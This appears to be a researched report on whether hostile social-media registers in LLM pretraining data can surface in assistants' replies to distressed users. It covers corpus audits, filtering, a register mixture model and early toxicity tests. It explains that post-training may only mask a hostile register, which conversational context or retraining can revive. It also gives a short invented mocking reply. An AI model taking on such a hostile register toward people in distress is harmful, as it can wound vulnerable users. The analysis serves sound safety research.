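# Social media registers in language model pretraining and their effect on supportive and clinical conversations

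## What a register is and how a chat model acquires one

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text, most of it from the web. That text includes encyclopedias, news and manuals, but also comment sections, forum quarrels and social media threads, where people often answer one another with insults, mockery or indifference. Many people now tell these assistants about grief, illness, debt and thoughts of suicide. Does that quarrelsome way of talking ever surface in such conversations, and does the later training that makes a model polite remove it or only make it rare? Answering these questions takes corpus linguistics, machine learning and clinical research. The linguistics comes first because it supplies the main term, register.

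### Three replies to one message

A register is a variety of language associated with a particular situation of use. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad describe any register by its situation, its pervasive linguistic features, and the function of those features. The situation includes who addresses whom, whether in speech or writing, whether the addressee can reply, and for what purpose. Pervasive features can occur anywhere but are much more common in this variety, and their function is the reason they suit the situation. In face-to-face conversation, the book's opening example, two people share a place and a time and talk about their own lives, so "I", "you" and questions occur far more often than in most other registers.

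The same analysis applies to replies to someone in trouble. Suppose a man writes, "I lost my job three weeks ago and I still haven't told my wife. I can't sleep. I feel like a fraud." The following replies are invented. In a forum argument, someone might answer, "So you've lied to your wife for three weeks and you're the victim? Grow up and tell her." On a peer-support forum, where people who share a problem answer one another, usually without clinical training, someone might write, "Same here in 2019. I hid it for two months and the hiding was worse than the layoff. I finally told my husband on a walk so I didn't have to look at him. You're not a fraud." A counselor might say, "You've been carrying this alone for three weeks, and you're not sleeping. What do you imagine would happen if she knew?"

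All of them lean toward telling the wife, but their language differs because their situations do. The forum poster writes for onlookers as much as for the man, so the poster asks a rhetorical question and settles the matter with an imperative. The peer's only credential is having been through something similar, so the peer writes largely in the first-person past tense. The counselor's job is to keep the talk on the client, so the counselor avoids "I" and asks a question meant to be answered. Distinguishing the forum poster from the counselor requires looking at the purpose of the question, because counting question marks and uses of "you" would not separate them.

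Biber and Conrad distinguish register from genre, style and dialect. Genre concerns the conventional structure of a whole text, such as how a letter opens and closes. Style, in their usage, reflects the taste of an author or period and has no functional connection to the situation. A dialect is shared by a group of speakers, each of whom switches between registers throughout the day.

Linguists can also measure register. Biber's 1988 scheme counts 67 linguistic features in a text and combines them into scores on six dimensions, which he derived from texts in 23 registers. One dimension runs from involved to informational production, roughly from chat to reference works, and another measures overt persuasion. Researchers now apply the scheme to model-written text, as in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) and *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026).

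Hostility can be treated as a register, rather than only a mood, because abusive talk has regular, countable grammatical habits that an analyst can tie to functions. Clarke and Grieve (2017), in *Dimensions of Abusive Language on Twitter*, applied a version of Biber's analysis to racist and sexist tweets and found that they varied along three dimensions: how interactive, how antagonistic and how attitudinal they were. The term "hostile register" covers a varied family of habits common in some online discussion, including insulting, mocking, sarcastic and dismissive talk.

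Register labels for web text are coarser than that. For *Register Always Matters* (2025), Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues trained small models on one register at a time, using a corpus whose classifier sorts pages into nine main registers. Discussion forums are a single class with about 314 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, which would include both a bereavement forum and a flame war.

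### Toxicity, content and persona

Studies of hostile output often measure toxicity instead of register. A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate of how likely readers are to find a text rude, insulting or threatening. The best-known classifier, Perspective API, comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective API scores insults, profanity, threats and identity attacks separately. According to Conversation AI, the research initiative that created the models, the score reflects a text's similarity to comments people have called toxic.

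The score is therefore a rough prediction of how readers will react. In the baseline test of *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only 50% of participants agreed about content that Perspective rated 90% likely to be toxic. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, after which nobody can use it to rerun old measurements.

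A reply can contain toxic language without being harmful, or be harmful without it. If a model tells the man with no job, "That's a shitty three weeks, and you're still a good husband. Who's around tonight?", the profanity score goes up although the reply is kind. If it gives him bad advice in a counselor's even tone, saying that his wife is better off not knowing and that a few drinks will help him sleep, the classifier will probably register nothing. A dismissive reply such as "Everyone loses a job sometimes, you'll be fine" also contains no rude word, but it may still drive him away.

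A persona, as distinct from a register, is the kind of speaker a model is imitating at a given moment, including its default assistant character. One persona can use several registers, as a nurse does when talking to a patient and then to a colleague on a break. Models can confuse the two. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age. Several treated the formality of a text as a sign of who had written it, and three of them relied on it so heavily that they scored at or below chance.

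The distinction matters in practice in sensitive dialogue, meaning a conversation in which the user is distressed, at risk, ill or seeking emotional or clinical support. A model that turns curt while still acting as an assistant has a different fault from one that has started playing an internet troll, and the two faults may need different fixes.

### From web text to assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer splits a huge body of text into tokens, without labeling passages as polite or rude. The model receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's numerical weights to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. It repeats this step across the whole corpus to minimize the sum of −log p(token | preceding tokens).

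Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. It can finish a recipe from the first few lines, or write the next post in a forum thread in the same tone. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting such a thread requires simulating its participants, with their goals, writing styles and dispositions.

Training a model to predict text also teaches it to recognize what kind of text it is processing, because this improves its predictions. The words "I lost my job and" continue differently on a joke forum, a support forum and a legal-advice board. A model that makes one average guess for all three is slightly less accurate at every token than a model that infers the kind of text from the earlier words. Training strengthens whatever internal machinery makes that inference.

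In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) worked this out for an artificial case. They generated each document by drawing a hidden "concept" and then producing tokens according to it. A concept is like the format of a Wikipedia biography, which tends to move from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the sentences so far. They proved that, under certain conditions, predictions settle on the right concept as examples accumulate. Small networks they trained on synthetic data showed the same ability, but only when the data had the concept structure. They acknowledge that real web text is messier.

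An older model shows the inference on real text. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters with a source label in front of every passage. The sources included 45 subreddits, the topic forums of the site Reddit. Given "My neighbor is" and the label Relationships, the model wrote that the neighbor was a jerk and the writer didn't know what to do. Under the label Legal, it wrote that the neighbor was threatening to sue over a pool. The team also used the model to rank the labels that best accounted for a given sentence. For "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent.", r/legaladvice ranked first. Small changes to a sentence can alter the ranking. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." dropped r/conspiracy out of the top three.

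Ordinary models get no source labels and have to work from the text alone, but they can use context as well as vocabulary. *A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) examined how Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google assistant model with 9 billion parameters, processed words that are slang in one sentence and literal in another, such as "fire" for a good movie and for a burning city. The study found a small set of internal features that responded more to the slang use in English, Hebrew and Russian: nine at one depth of the network and ten at another, where shuffled labels produced fewer than one on average. Adjusting those features changed how formal the model's output was in these languages and six others. The study covers casual rather than hostile speech, but it is direct evidence that a model can internally represent a register that it both detects and produces, and that it still does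 so after it has become an assistant.

Post-training turns a base model into a chat model. Developers format text as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant. Even a base model will play the Assistant if given enough cues, and one early method put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request. Post-training also changes the model's weights. Developers train the model on example answers, then use feedback to reinforce helpful and thoughtful responses and weaken inaccurate or harmful ones. According to Marks and colleagues, this refines one of the many characters the base model can simulate, though they are unsure how complete that account is. If it is roughly right, the other characters remain in the model after post-training.

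### The mixture formula

One line of probability captures the idea:

p(next | context) = sum over registers r of p(r | context) × p(next | context, r)

The left side is the probability of the next token given everything so far. On the right, p(next | context, r) is the token's probability if the text is in register r, and p(r | context) is the register's weight in this context. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to the register's share before any context, p(r), times the probability of this context in that register, p(context | r). Xie and colleagues write the same formula with concepts in place of registers. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) builds its mixture from components such as the sources of the training text, some toxic and some polite.

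In a hypothetical example with only two registers, hostile and everything else, 3% of the text is hostile and the context is 10 times more likely in hostile text than in the rest. The hostile register's score is 0.03 × 10 = 0.30, and the score for the rest is 0.97 × 1 = 0.97. The hostile weight is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.97), or about 24%.

If post-training cuts the 3% to 0.03%, the same context yields 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.9997), or about 0.3%, and most users would never notice anything. But a context that is 1,000 times more likely in hostile text yields 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9997), or about 23%, which is close to what the first context yielded before post-training.

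Three hostile sentences in a conversation can produce a factor of 1,000 if each is 10 times more likely in hostile text and they count independently, because the factors multiply. The model's own words also become part of the context. If the weight on hostile text is 24%, a single generated phrase that is 10 times more likely in hostile text raises it to about 76%, so a reply that starts out hostile tends to stay hostile.

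Real models respond more sluggishly than this. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a close relative of the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta. They filled the context with up to 128 questions and answers in which the assistant had answered as, say, a psychopath or a narcissist would. Then they measured the probability that it would answer the next question in the same vein. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

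log odds after the context = log odds before it + evidence from N examples

The evidence grew as N to the power 1 − α, which is slower than N. With α at an illustrative value of 0.5, it would take nine hostile sentences instead of three to provide the same evidence. The probability of an in-character answer stayed low, rose steeply over a short stretch and then leveled off. The fitted formula predicted behavior on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. Adding a fixed direction to the model's internal activity could also shift the whole curve, much as changing the share before any context would.

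That is good support for the shape of the formula. But the tests used yes-or-no answers about personality and targeted one concept at a time, so they don't measure how much weight a hostile register has in any model. The formula is also an idealization, because no network stores a table of registers, and some web pages in Myntti and colleagues' corpus fit two of the classifier's labels or none.

### Masking and removal

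Post-training could make hostile replies disappear by masking the register or by removing it. Masking makes a register rare in ordinary use but leaves it recoverable by context or modest retraining. Post-training could do this by lowering the register's weight while leaving p(next | context, r) unchanged. Removal damages the skill itself, so that the model can no longer readily produce the register in any context, even after modest retraining.

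Cutting a component's weight from 3% to 0.03% only masks it, even if the model looks clean in everyday tests. Wolf and colleagues proved this more generally: if an ill-behaved component keeps any weight above zero and is distinct enough from the rest, some prompt will bring it out.

Retraining needs a separate test because it can directly raise the register's share, p(r). Raising p(r) a hundredfold reverses a hundredfold cut, even if the conversation contains no hostile words. One successful recovery is enough to show that the register was masked, but failed attempts can't prove it was removed, because a better attempt might succeed.

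Masking still helps a person who writes to an assistant at three in the morning, because in the ordinary case 0.3% is much better than 24%. Developers may even want to keep part of the skill, since a model has to recognize abuse to help someone make sense of an abusive message. The concern is that some contexts increase the register's weight again, and people in distress might produce such contexts without meaning to.

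### The four links

For hostile web text to reach a distressed person through an assistant, four things have to be true.

1. The corpus contains hostile text. Otherwise the register has no share to begin with. How large the share is depends on which sites the developer collects and what the filters discard.

2. The model learns that text as a usable register. Repeating a memorized insult would not count. The model has to be able to produce fresh mockery about a subject, such as a hidden job loss, that it never saw anyone mock in those words.

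3. Sensitive dialogue evokes the register. Here even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Confessions of distress may be commoner in support forums than in quarrels, and a message that is only a third as likely in hostile text as elsewhere would lower the illustrative weight from 3% to about 1%. A user who swears at the assistant, or whose story resembles the posts that draw ridicule online, pushes it the other way.

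4. Post-training leaves the register within reach, so that contexts from real sensitive conversations, and not only a determined attacker's, can bring it back. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues from 2025 in which emotional conversations could move models away from the internal activity that goes with the Assistant character. Moving away from the Assistant is not the same as moving toward hostility, however.

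The effect requires every link in the chain to hold. A cold answer to a distressed user is not enough to show that they all do, because the model could have learned the coldness from official letters and clinical paperwork, or from post-training that rewarded short, cautious replies.

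## How much forum and hostile text training corpora contain

The first step in the argument is that the training data contain hostile text. This is the easiest step to check, at least for corpora that anyone can download. Researchers have checked several times, and their estimates range from one document in ten thousand to one in six, mostly because they counted different things. They counted hate speech, words on a list, or pages that promote harm. None of them counted the hostile register itself, and all of these measures can miss a sarcastic or dismissive reply that contains no slur.

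### Three audits

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that adds a new crawl roughly every month. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) took 1% of the files from the late 2020 crawl and kept 5.8 million pages after filtering by language. They ran three hate-speech detectors on them: DELIMIT, a neural classifier trained on social media posts; HateSonar, a simpler statistical classifier trained on forum and Twitter text; and a list of hateful phrases from the Hatebase database.

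Two years later, in *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) compared ten corpora using the same tools. The corpora included C4 (Google's cleaned version of Common Crawl) and OpenWebText (a public imitation of the text OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2). To find hostile text, they ran a classifier trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter on each sentence. They also searched for words from a published taxonomy of offensive terms.

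Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, wrote detailed guidelines for OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Omni and used it to judge a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer cleaned crawl, for harmful content. Their prompt separates "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" pages, which discuss it, as a news report on a riot or a guide to suicide prevention does.

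| Audit | Corpus | Detector | What makes a page count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl | DELIMIT | Classifier labels it hate speech | 5.2% |
| | Common Crawl | HateSonar | Classifier labels it hate speech | 4.0% |
| | Common Crawl | Hatebase phrases | Three or more matches | 6.4% |
| Elazar and colleagues | OpenWebText | Toxicity classifier | One flagged sentence | 16.5% |
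| | OpenWebText | Word taxonomy | One match | 13.8% |
| | C4 | Toxicity classifier | One flagged sentence | 5.75% |
| | C4 | Word taxonomy | One match | 0.01% |
| Mendu and colleagues | Common Crawl | GPT-4 Omni prompt | Page promotes harm | 4.1% |
| | C4 | GPT-4 Omni prompt | Page promotes harm | 2.1% |
| | FineWeb | GPT-4 Omni prompt | Page promotes harm | 3.9% |

The topical pages were more numerous in the cleaned corpora: 3.4% of Common Crawl, 6.8% of C4 and 10.6% of FineWeb.

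### Why the figures differ so much

Document length may explain much of the difference between OpenWebText's and C4's toxicity scores. If one flagged sentence is enough to mark a whole document as toxic, long documents will be marked more often. The median OpenWebText document has 634 tokens and the median C4 document has 227, or about 32 and 11 sentences at 20 tokens each. If the classifier flags 0.5% of sentences in both corpora, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.995³², or about 15%, for the longer document and 1 − 0.995¹¹, or about 5%, for the shorter one. Elazar and colleagues report similar figures, 16.5% and 5.75%, so the two corpora may be about equally rude per sentence. The estimate is crude, since it uses medians and assumes that rude sentences are scattered evenly, but it is a good reason not to treat OpenWebText's higher score as evidence of a more toxic source. *RealToxicityPrompts*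 (2020), which used Perspective API, put OpenWebText's toxic share at about 2%.

The word taxonomy has the same weakness, because longer documents are more likely to contain at least one match. It flags 17% of documents in peS2o, a collection of academic papers, which is the highest share among the ten corpora. It flags 16.6% in S2ORC, a related collection whose median document is more than 4,500 tokens long. Per million tokens, however, S2ORC contains about 134 offensive words that do not name a minority, compared with 458 in OpenWebText.

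C4's 0.01% is also low because its builders had already removed pages by keyword, so a later word search mostly measures how well the two word lists agree. Elazar and colleagues found only 47 offensive words that did not refer to minorities in all of C4, compared with millions in the unfiltered web corpora, but they also found 158,000 offensive references to minorities that the filter had missed. Their classifier still flagged 5.75% of the documents, which they interpreted as a sign of subtler toxicity that their word search did not catch.

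The number of listed phrases a page must contain to be counted can change the result by more than a factor of ten. Luccioni and Viviano found at least one Hatebase phrase on 17.8% of pages, at least three on 6.4%, and at least ten on 1.2%. They chose three as their threshold because lists of this kind produce many false positives.

The largest disagreement is about what counts as hateful. In the Common Crawl sample of Mendu and colleagues, more than half of the toxic pages were sexual. Pages that promote hate or violence made up 0.2% of the sample, and 0.3% of both C4 and FineWeb. The three hate-speech figures from 2021 for Common Crawl are all at least twenty times higher than that 0.2%. Missed pages explain little of the gap, because the prompt found 61% of the pages that promoted hate or violence in a test set of 491 pages labeled by experts. Different definitions probably explain more.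 Many of the pages that DELIMIT flagged were pornography with violence toward an ethnic group, which could count as sexual harm under the newer scheme. HateSonar flagged debates about racial supremacy, some of which might now count as topical.

Keyword searches also match pages that only mention an insult. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over FineWeb with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, indexed a filtered version of FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus, so that they could search all of it instead of a sample. They searched the German part for "Halt die Fresse", roughly "shut your trap". The top results included a page of translations, a humor wiki, a collection of sayings and a listing for a mug in a band's fan shop. A count of matches would include these pages along with real quarrels. The top results are not typical of the rest, however, because a search engine ranks pages that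 repeat a phrase above pages where someone uses it once in anger.

The figures also include pages with a calm tone. The largest toxic category in FineWeb is self-inflicted harm, which 1.6% of pages promote. Most of these pages concern extreme dieting or suicidal ideation, and Mendu and colleagues give the example of a how-to page on vomiting quietly. Such a page is evidence of harmful content, not of a hostile register. Perspective API caught 51% of the toxic pages in their test set, while the prompt caught 79%.

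Pages that openly promote hate therefore seem to make up well under 1% of these corpora, and pages with at least one abusive sentence perhaps 5% or more. Nobody has measured how much text is merely contemptuous.

### How much is conversation

Forum text is easier to count than hostile text, because a page's layout and purpose usually show what it is. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats. They had a large Llama model label a sample of pages, then trained a small classifier to reproduce those labels. Comment sections made up 8.3% of the corpus, the fourth-largest format after personal blogs, product pages and news articles. Question-and-answer forums, such as Quora and Stack Exchange, made up another 0.8%.

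The "comment section" label covers discussion forums, Reddit threads, and the comments below news stories and blog posts, because the labeling model could not reliably distinguish forums from comment sections. Each page is labeled only by its most prominent format. A long news story with forty comments below it may count as news, so 9.1% is probably a low estimate of the conversation in the corpus. The classifier also makes mistakes. It agreed with the large model on the format of 92% of the pages where the large model was confident.

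Myntti and colleagues' much larger corpus, HPLT v2, contains 314 billion tokens of forum text, which also share one label, "interactive discussion". Neither classification records the tone of the text.

Some corpora add social media directly. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus of about 3.06 trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI. The paper's summary table lists 89 billion tokens from Reddit, or 2.9% of the total, although the section on Reddit gives 80 billion. The posts date from December 2005 to March 2023. Because they are short, they make up a larger share of the documents, nearly 9% (377 million of 4.4 billion).

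Dolma's ordinary web pages may contain more conversation than its labeled Reddit subset. They total 2,479 billion tokens. If forums and comment sections made up 9.1% of those pages, as they do in the corpus of Wettig and colleagues, they would contribute about 226 billion tokens, two and a half times the Reddit subset. The two corpora were cleaned differently, so the true figure could be well above or below that.

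A corpus can also depend on Reddit while containing almost no Reddit conversation. For GPT-2, OpenAI built a corpus called WebText by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three, which it took as a sign that someone had found the page worth reading. The text came from the linked pages, such as news stories, blog posts and tutorials. OpenWebText copies this recipe, so its 16.5% toxicity measures articles that Reddit users shared and is little evidence of how they talk to each other. People who say GPT-2 was "trained on Reddit" often miss this distinction between linked pages and Reddit conversation.

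### What cleaning removes

Developers apply several kinds of filter before training, and these affect hostile and conversational text in different ways.

A blocklist is the bluntest of these filters, and it removes obscene words more reliably than hostility. C4's builders dropped any page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities. That rule removes abusive pages that use those words, but also forum threads where someone swears in sympathy. It keeps a page that calls a laid-off man a pathetic liar if the page contains no listed words.

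Quality filters usually select for informative or well-formed prose rather than screening out hostile text. One common method trains a small language model on Wikipedia and ranks web pages by perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts them. Luccioni and Viviano divided their sample into thirds by this score. Pages with three or more sexual terms made up 3.11% of the lowest-quality third and 0.42% of the highest. The hate speech detector DELIMIT flagged nearly the same share of both, 5.66% of the lowest third and 5.77% of the highest, while the share flagged by HateSonar fell from 5.09% to 3.47%. Apparently, hate speech written in well-formed sentences can resemble Wikipedia closely enough to score well.

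Newer quality filters can push the share of conversation in either direction. Wettig and colleagues compared two, each of which kept the best-scoring 30 billion or so of the 200 billion tokens:

| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
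| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |

FineWeb-Edu's filter scores pages for educational value, which nearly halves the share of comment sections. The DCLM filter raises that share by half. It selects text that resembles a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The set also includes popular answers from r/explainlikeimfive, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, which may partly explain the increase. Both filters reduce the total amount of forum text, from about 17 billion tokens to 3.7 billion with DCLM and 1.3 billion with FineWeb-Edu. But the share matters more for a model, because the developer trains it on the same number of tokens either way. It is unknown whether the remaining forum pages are friendlier than the discarded ones.

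Toxicity classifiers target hostile text directly, but how much they remove depends on the threshold the developer chooses. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues trained two small classifiers on a public set of toxic comments, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise unsafe material, and deleted individual sentences that scored above a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3% of the web text, and a threshold of 0.0004 removed 29.1–34.9%. They used 0.4 because they needed enough text to reach their target size, although the lower threshold generally gave better benchmark results. They also found that their quality filters, toxicity filters and deduplication overlapped very little in what they removed, so a developer can't rely on quality filters alone to remove hostile text.

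Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, cut 53.2% of Dolma's web documents for repeated URLs, then 14.9% of the remainder for identical text, and then 18.7% of paragraphs. In the Reddit subset, it removed only whole duplicate posts. This catches "copypasta", blocks of text that users paste into many threads as a joke, but keeps one-time quarrels that users write in their own words. Deduplication therefore reduces the share of stock insults relative to original ones, though no audit has measured by how much.

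Dolma's Reddit subset went through further filters, which changed it more than any toxicity threshold could. The builders dropped comments under 500 characters, opening posts under 400, and comments with fewer than three net votes, partly because they considered low-scoring comments more likely to set off emotionally charged exchanges. They also excluded 26,123 banned or sexually explicit forums and everything that moderators had deleted. The length rule alone would discard most one-line put-downs, but also many kind replies. In the invented replies to the man who had lost his job, both the forum poster's jab and the peer's story are under 200 characters. The remaining text is long and popular, which favors careful advice but also well-received public scolding.

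### Newer corpora and closed models

Recent open corpora have moved away from raw Reddit posts but still contain plenty of other conversation. OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's model of late 2024, omitted Dolma's Reddit subset and took most of its text from web pages chosen by the DCLM filter, which favors comment sections. *Olmo 3* (2025) also has no Reddit source in its main pretraining mix, but a later training stage includes study questions that a model wrote from Reddit posts. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which contains only openly licensed or public-domain text, excludes Reddit but includes sources where people mostly argue about software, such as Stack Exchange, discussions on the code-hosting site GitHub and chat logs from the Ubuntu software community.

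Little is public about the corpora behind the most widely used assistants. Soldaini and colleagues note that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed almost nothing about their data, sometimes not even the amount, and that the makers of Llama 2 and Mistral released the models without the training text. GPT-3, from 2020, is among the last leading OpenAI models with a published data mixture. Altemir Marinas and colleagues point out that more than 80% of the tokens collected for it came from Common Crawl. But OpenAI did not sample its sources in proportion to their size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that an enlarged WebText made up about 4% of the collected tokens and 22% of those used in training, so the stored files alone would not have revealed the training mixture.

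Contracts and court filings are some indirect evidence that developers want Reddit's conversations. In its February 2024 filing for a stock market listing, Reddit reported data-licensing contracts worth a total of $203 million over two to three years. It announced a deal with Google that month and one with OpenAI in May. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company's software kept collecting Reddit pages after Anthropic said it had stopped. The complaint cites a 2021 paper by Anthropic researchers that listed forums with high-quality text, including relationship advice. Anthropic disputed the claims. In October 2025 Reddit also sued the search company Perplexity and three data-collection firms.

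The deals gave companies access to posts, and Reddit's lawsuits allege that others took posts without permission. Neither the deals nor the lawsuits show how many posts were used in pretraining, how they were filtered, or whether a company mainly wanted recent posts for its assistant to look up while answering. A developer with paid access could also select gentle forums and skip cruel ones, which is harder with an open web crawl.

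### Supportive talk in the same forums

The 9% of the corpus that is forum text includes hostility, but also posts by people who are ill, lonely or frightened, and replies to them. *Organize the Web* gives figures for a very rough estimate of how much of the corpus these exchanges make up. Pages on health, including mental health, make up 6.5% of the corpus, and pages on family, friends and relationships make up 4.8%. Wettig and colleagues found topic and format to be nearly independent overall. If that holds here, forum and comment pages on these subjects make up about 11.3% × 9.1%, or 1% of the corpus, which is some 2 billion tokens. This total includes diet arguments and veterinary questions as well as consolation, but it is several times the 0.2–0.3% of pages that Mendu and colleagues judged to promote hate or violence.

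Supportive forum talk also varies. In *Exploring Self-Identified Counseling Expertise in Online Support Forums* (2021), Lahnala, Zhao and colleagues compared how peers and self-identified mental health professionals replied to Reddit users who had asked for help with their mental health. A classifier could tell the two groups apart by their language, so a model trained on such threads could learn both ways of helping. The professionals' credentials were self-reported, and the differences in language do not establish which replies helped people more.

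This makes the net effect of removing forums hard to predict. A filter that removes half of the comment sections also removes roughly half of the text from which a model might learn how ordinary people comfort each other. Under FineWeb-Edu's filter, for example, pages on health rise from 6.5% to 14.3% of the corpus, while pages on family, friends and relationships fall from 4.8% to 1.3%. The filtered corpus therefore has proportionally more medical text about depression and less about how to talk to a friend who has it.

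### From a share to a reply

In the mixture formula, an audit estimates only p(r), the share of a register before any context, and it does so for text as stored, before the developer decides how often to sample each source. The model's behavior in a sensitive conversation depends just as much on p(context | r), the probability of such a conversation within each register, which none of these audits measured. For example, an audit would give the same score to two corpora that are both 3% hostile, even if the hostile text in one consists of insults about football and in the other of mocking replies to people who have just confessed to something.

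Measuring how people respond to cries for help would require examining each message together with its reply, rather than single pages or sentences. This is no longer possible for some corpora because their builders separated the two. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues tried three ways of laying out Reddit threads and chose to treat every post and comment as a separate document, because small models trained that way did best on general benchmarks. A long, scornful comment can therefore appear in Dolma's Reddit subset without the message that provoked it.

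## How raw models and Reddit-trained chatbots answer hostile and distressed users

Researchers can test directly whether a model trained on hostile pages will write hostile text, and to whom, by giving it some words and reading what it adds. Counting the pages can't establish this. Most of these tests date from 2019 to 2021, before developers routinely trained models to be assistants, so they are a poor guide to today's products. They are still useful because most of the models, which had between 90 million and 175 billion parameters, had no post-training, so the results come close to showing what web text and Reddit alone teach a model.

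### Half a sentence from the web

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts* from 100,000 English sentences in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective API's toxicity scale, so toxic sentences are far more common in the set than in the corpus. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as a prompt. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or higher and counted as toxic, while about 77,000 scored lower and counted as non-toxic.

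Five models each wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. The team reported two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or higher.

| Model | Worst score, non-toxic prompts | Worst score, toxic prompts | Any toxic output, non-toxic prompts | Any toxic output, toxic prompts |
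|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 (small) | 0.51 | 0.75 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, web label | 0.52 | 0.73 | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia label | 0.49 | 0.71 | 44% | 82% |

The 48% is the share of non-toxic prompts for which GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25, so it does not mean that half of the model's output was toxic. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a rate of 2.6% per continuation would produce that figure, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ is about 0.48. Prompts differ in risk, so the true average is somewhat higher. The same calculation for toxic prompts gives about 8%. A user normally sees one reply, so these lower figures are closer to what a user would have experienced.

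Some of the "non-toxic" prompts also led toward an insult. Among 1,225 prompts that drew at least one continuation scoring 0.9 from every model in the table, those that were not toxic themselves tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of".

GPT-3 is over a thousand times larger than the GPT-2 tested here and did no better. GPT-1 learned from books rather than web pages and did worst, which Gehman and colleagues attribute to the toxicity of that book collection. So hostile output alone doesn't show that a model learned hostility from forums. CTRL, the model with source labels, wrote much less toxic text than the others when given only its Wikipedia label, but lost most of that advantage when given half a sentence. The mixture formula would predict this, because the label lowers the hostile register's weight at the start and a dozen words of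 context can raise it again.

The team also scored the training text for toxicity and found that 2.1% of documents in OpenWebText were toxic. In WebText, the corpus OpenAI used, 4.3% were toxic, even though OpenAI had blocked a list of offensive subreddits.

They then tried to repair GPT-2. The simplest method that worked well was continual pretraining, meaning further next-token training of an existing model on new text, in this case non-toxic documents from OpenWebText. For comparison they also trained a copy on toxic documents. The figures are the share of cases with at least one toxic continuation in 25:

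| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| After clean text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| After toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

Training on clean text cut toxic output by almost three-quarters when the model had no prompt, but only by a third after a toxic prompt. This pattern would appear if the training masked toxic behavior rather than removing it, although the measure exaggerates the pattern. It counts whether at least one of 25 tries is toxic, which pushes scores toward 100%. Blocking a list of profanities and slurs in GPT-2's output barely helped, presumably because people can be hostile in ordinary words. With the block in place, 43% of non-toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic output in 25 tries.

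These findings all concern models finishing a sentence that someone else started. Replying to a person is a different task, and models trained on conversation provide better evidence about it.

### Chatbots trained on Reddit threads

*DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes a Microsoft chatbot that used GPT-2's architecture and was trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges posted between 2005 and 2017. The team excluded many subreddits likely to be offensive and dropped any exchange whose reply contained a phrase on a large blocklist. As they describe it, this check did not cover the message being answered, so the model could still learn how people respond to abuse. They withheld the code for generating replies because of "occasional toxic outputs" and warned that the model might agree with offensive statements.

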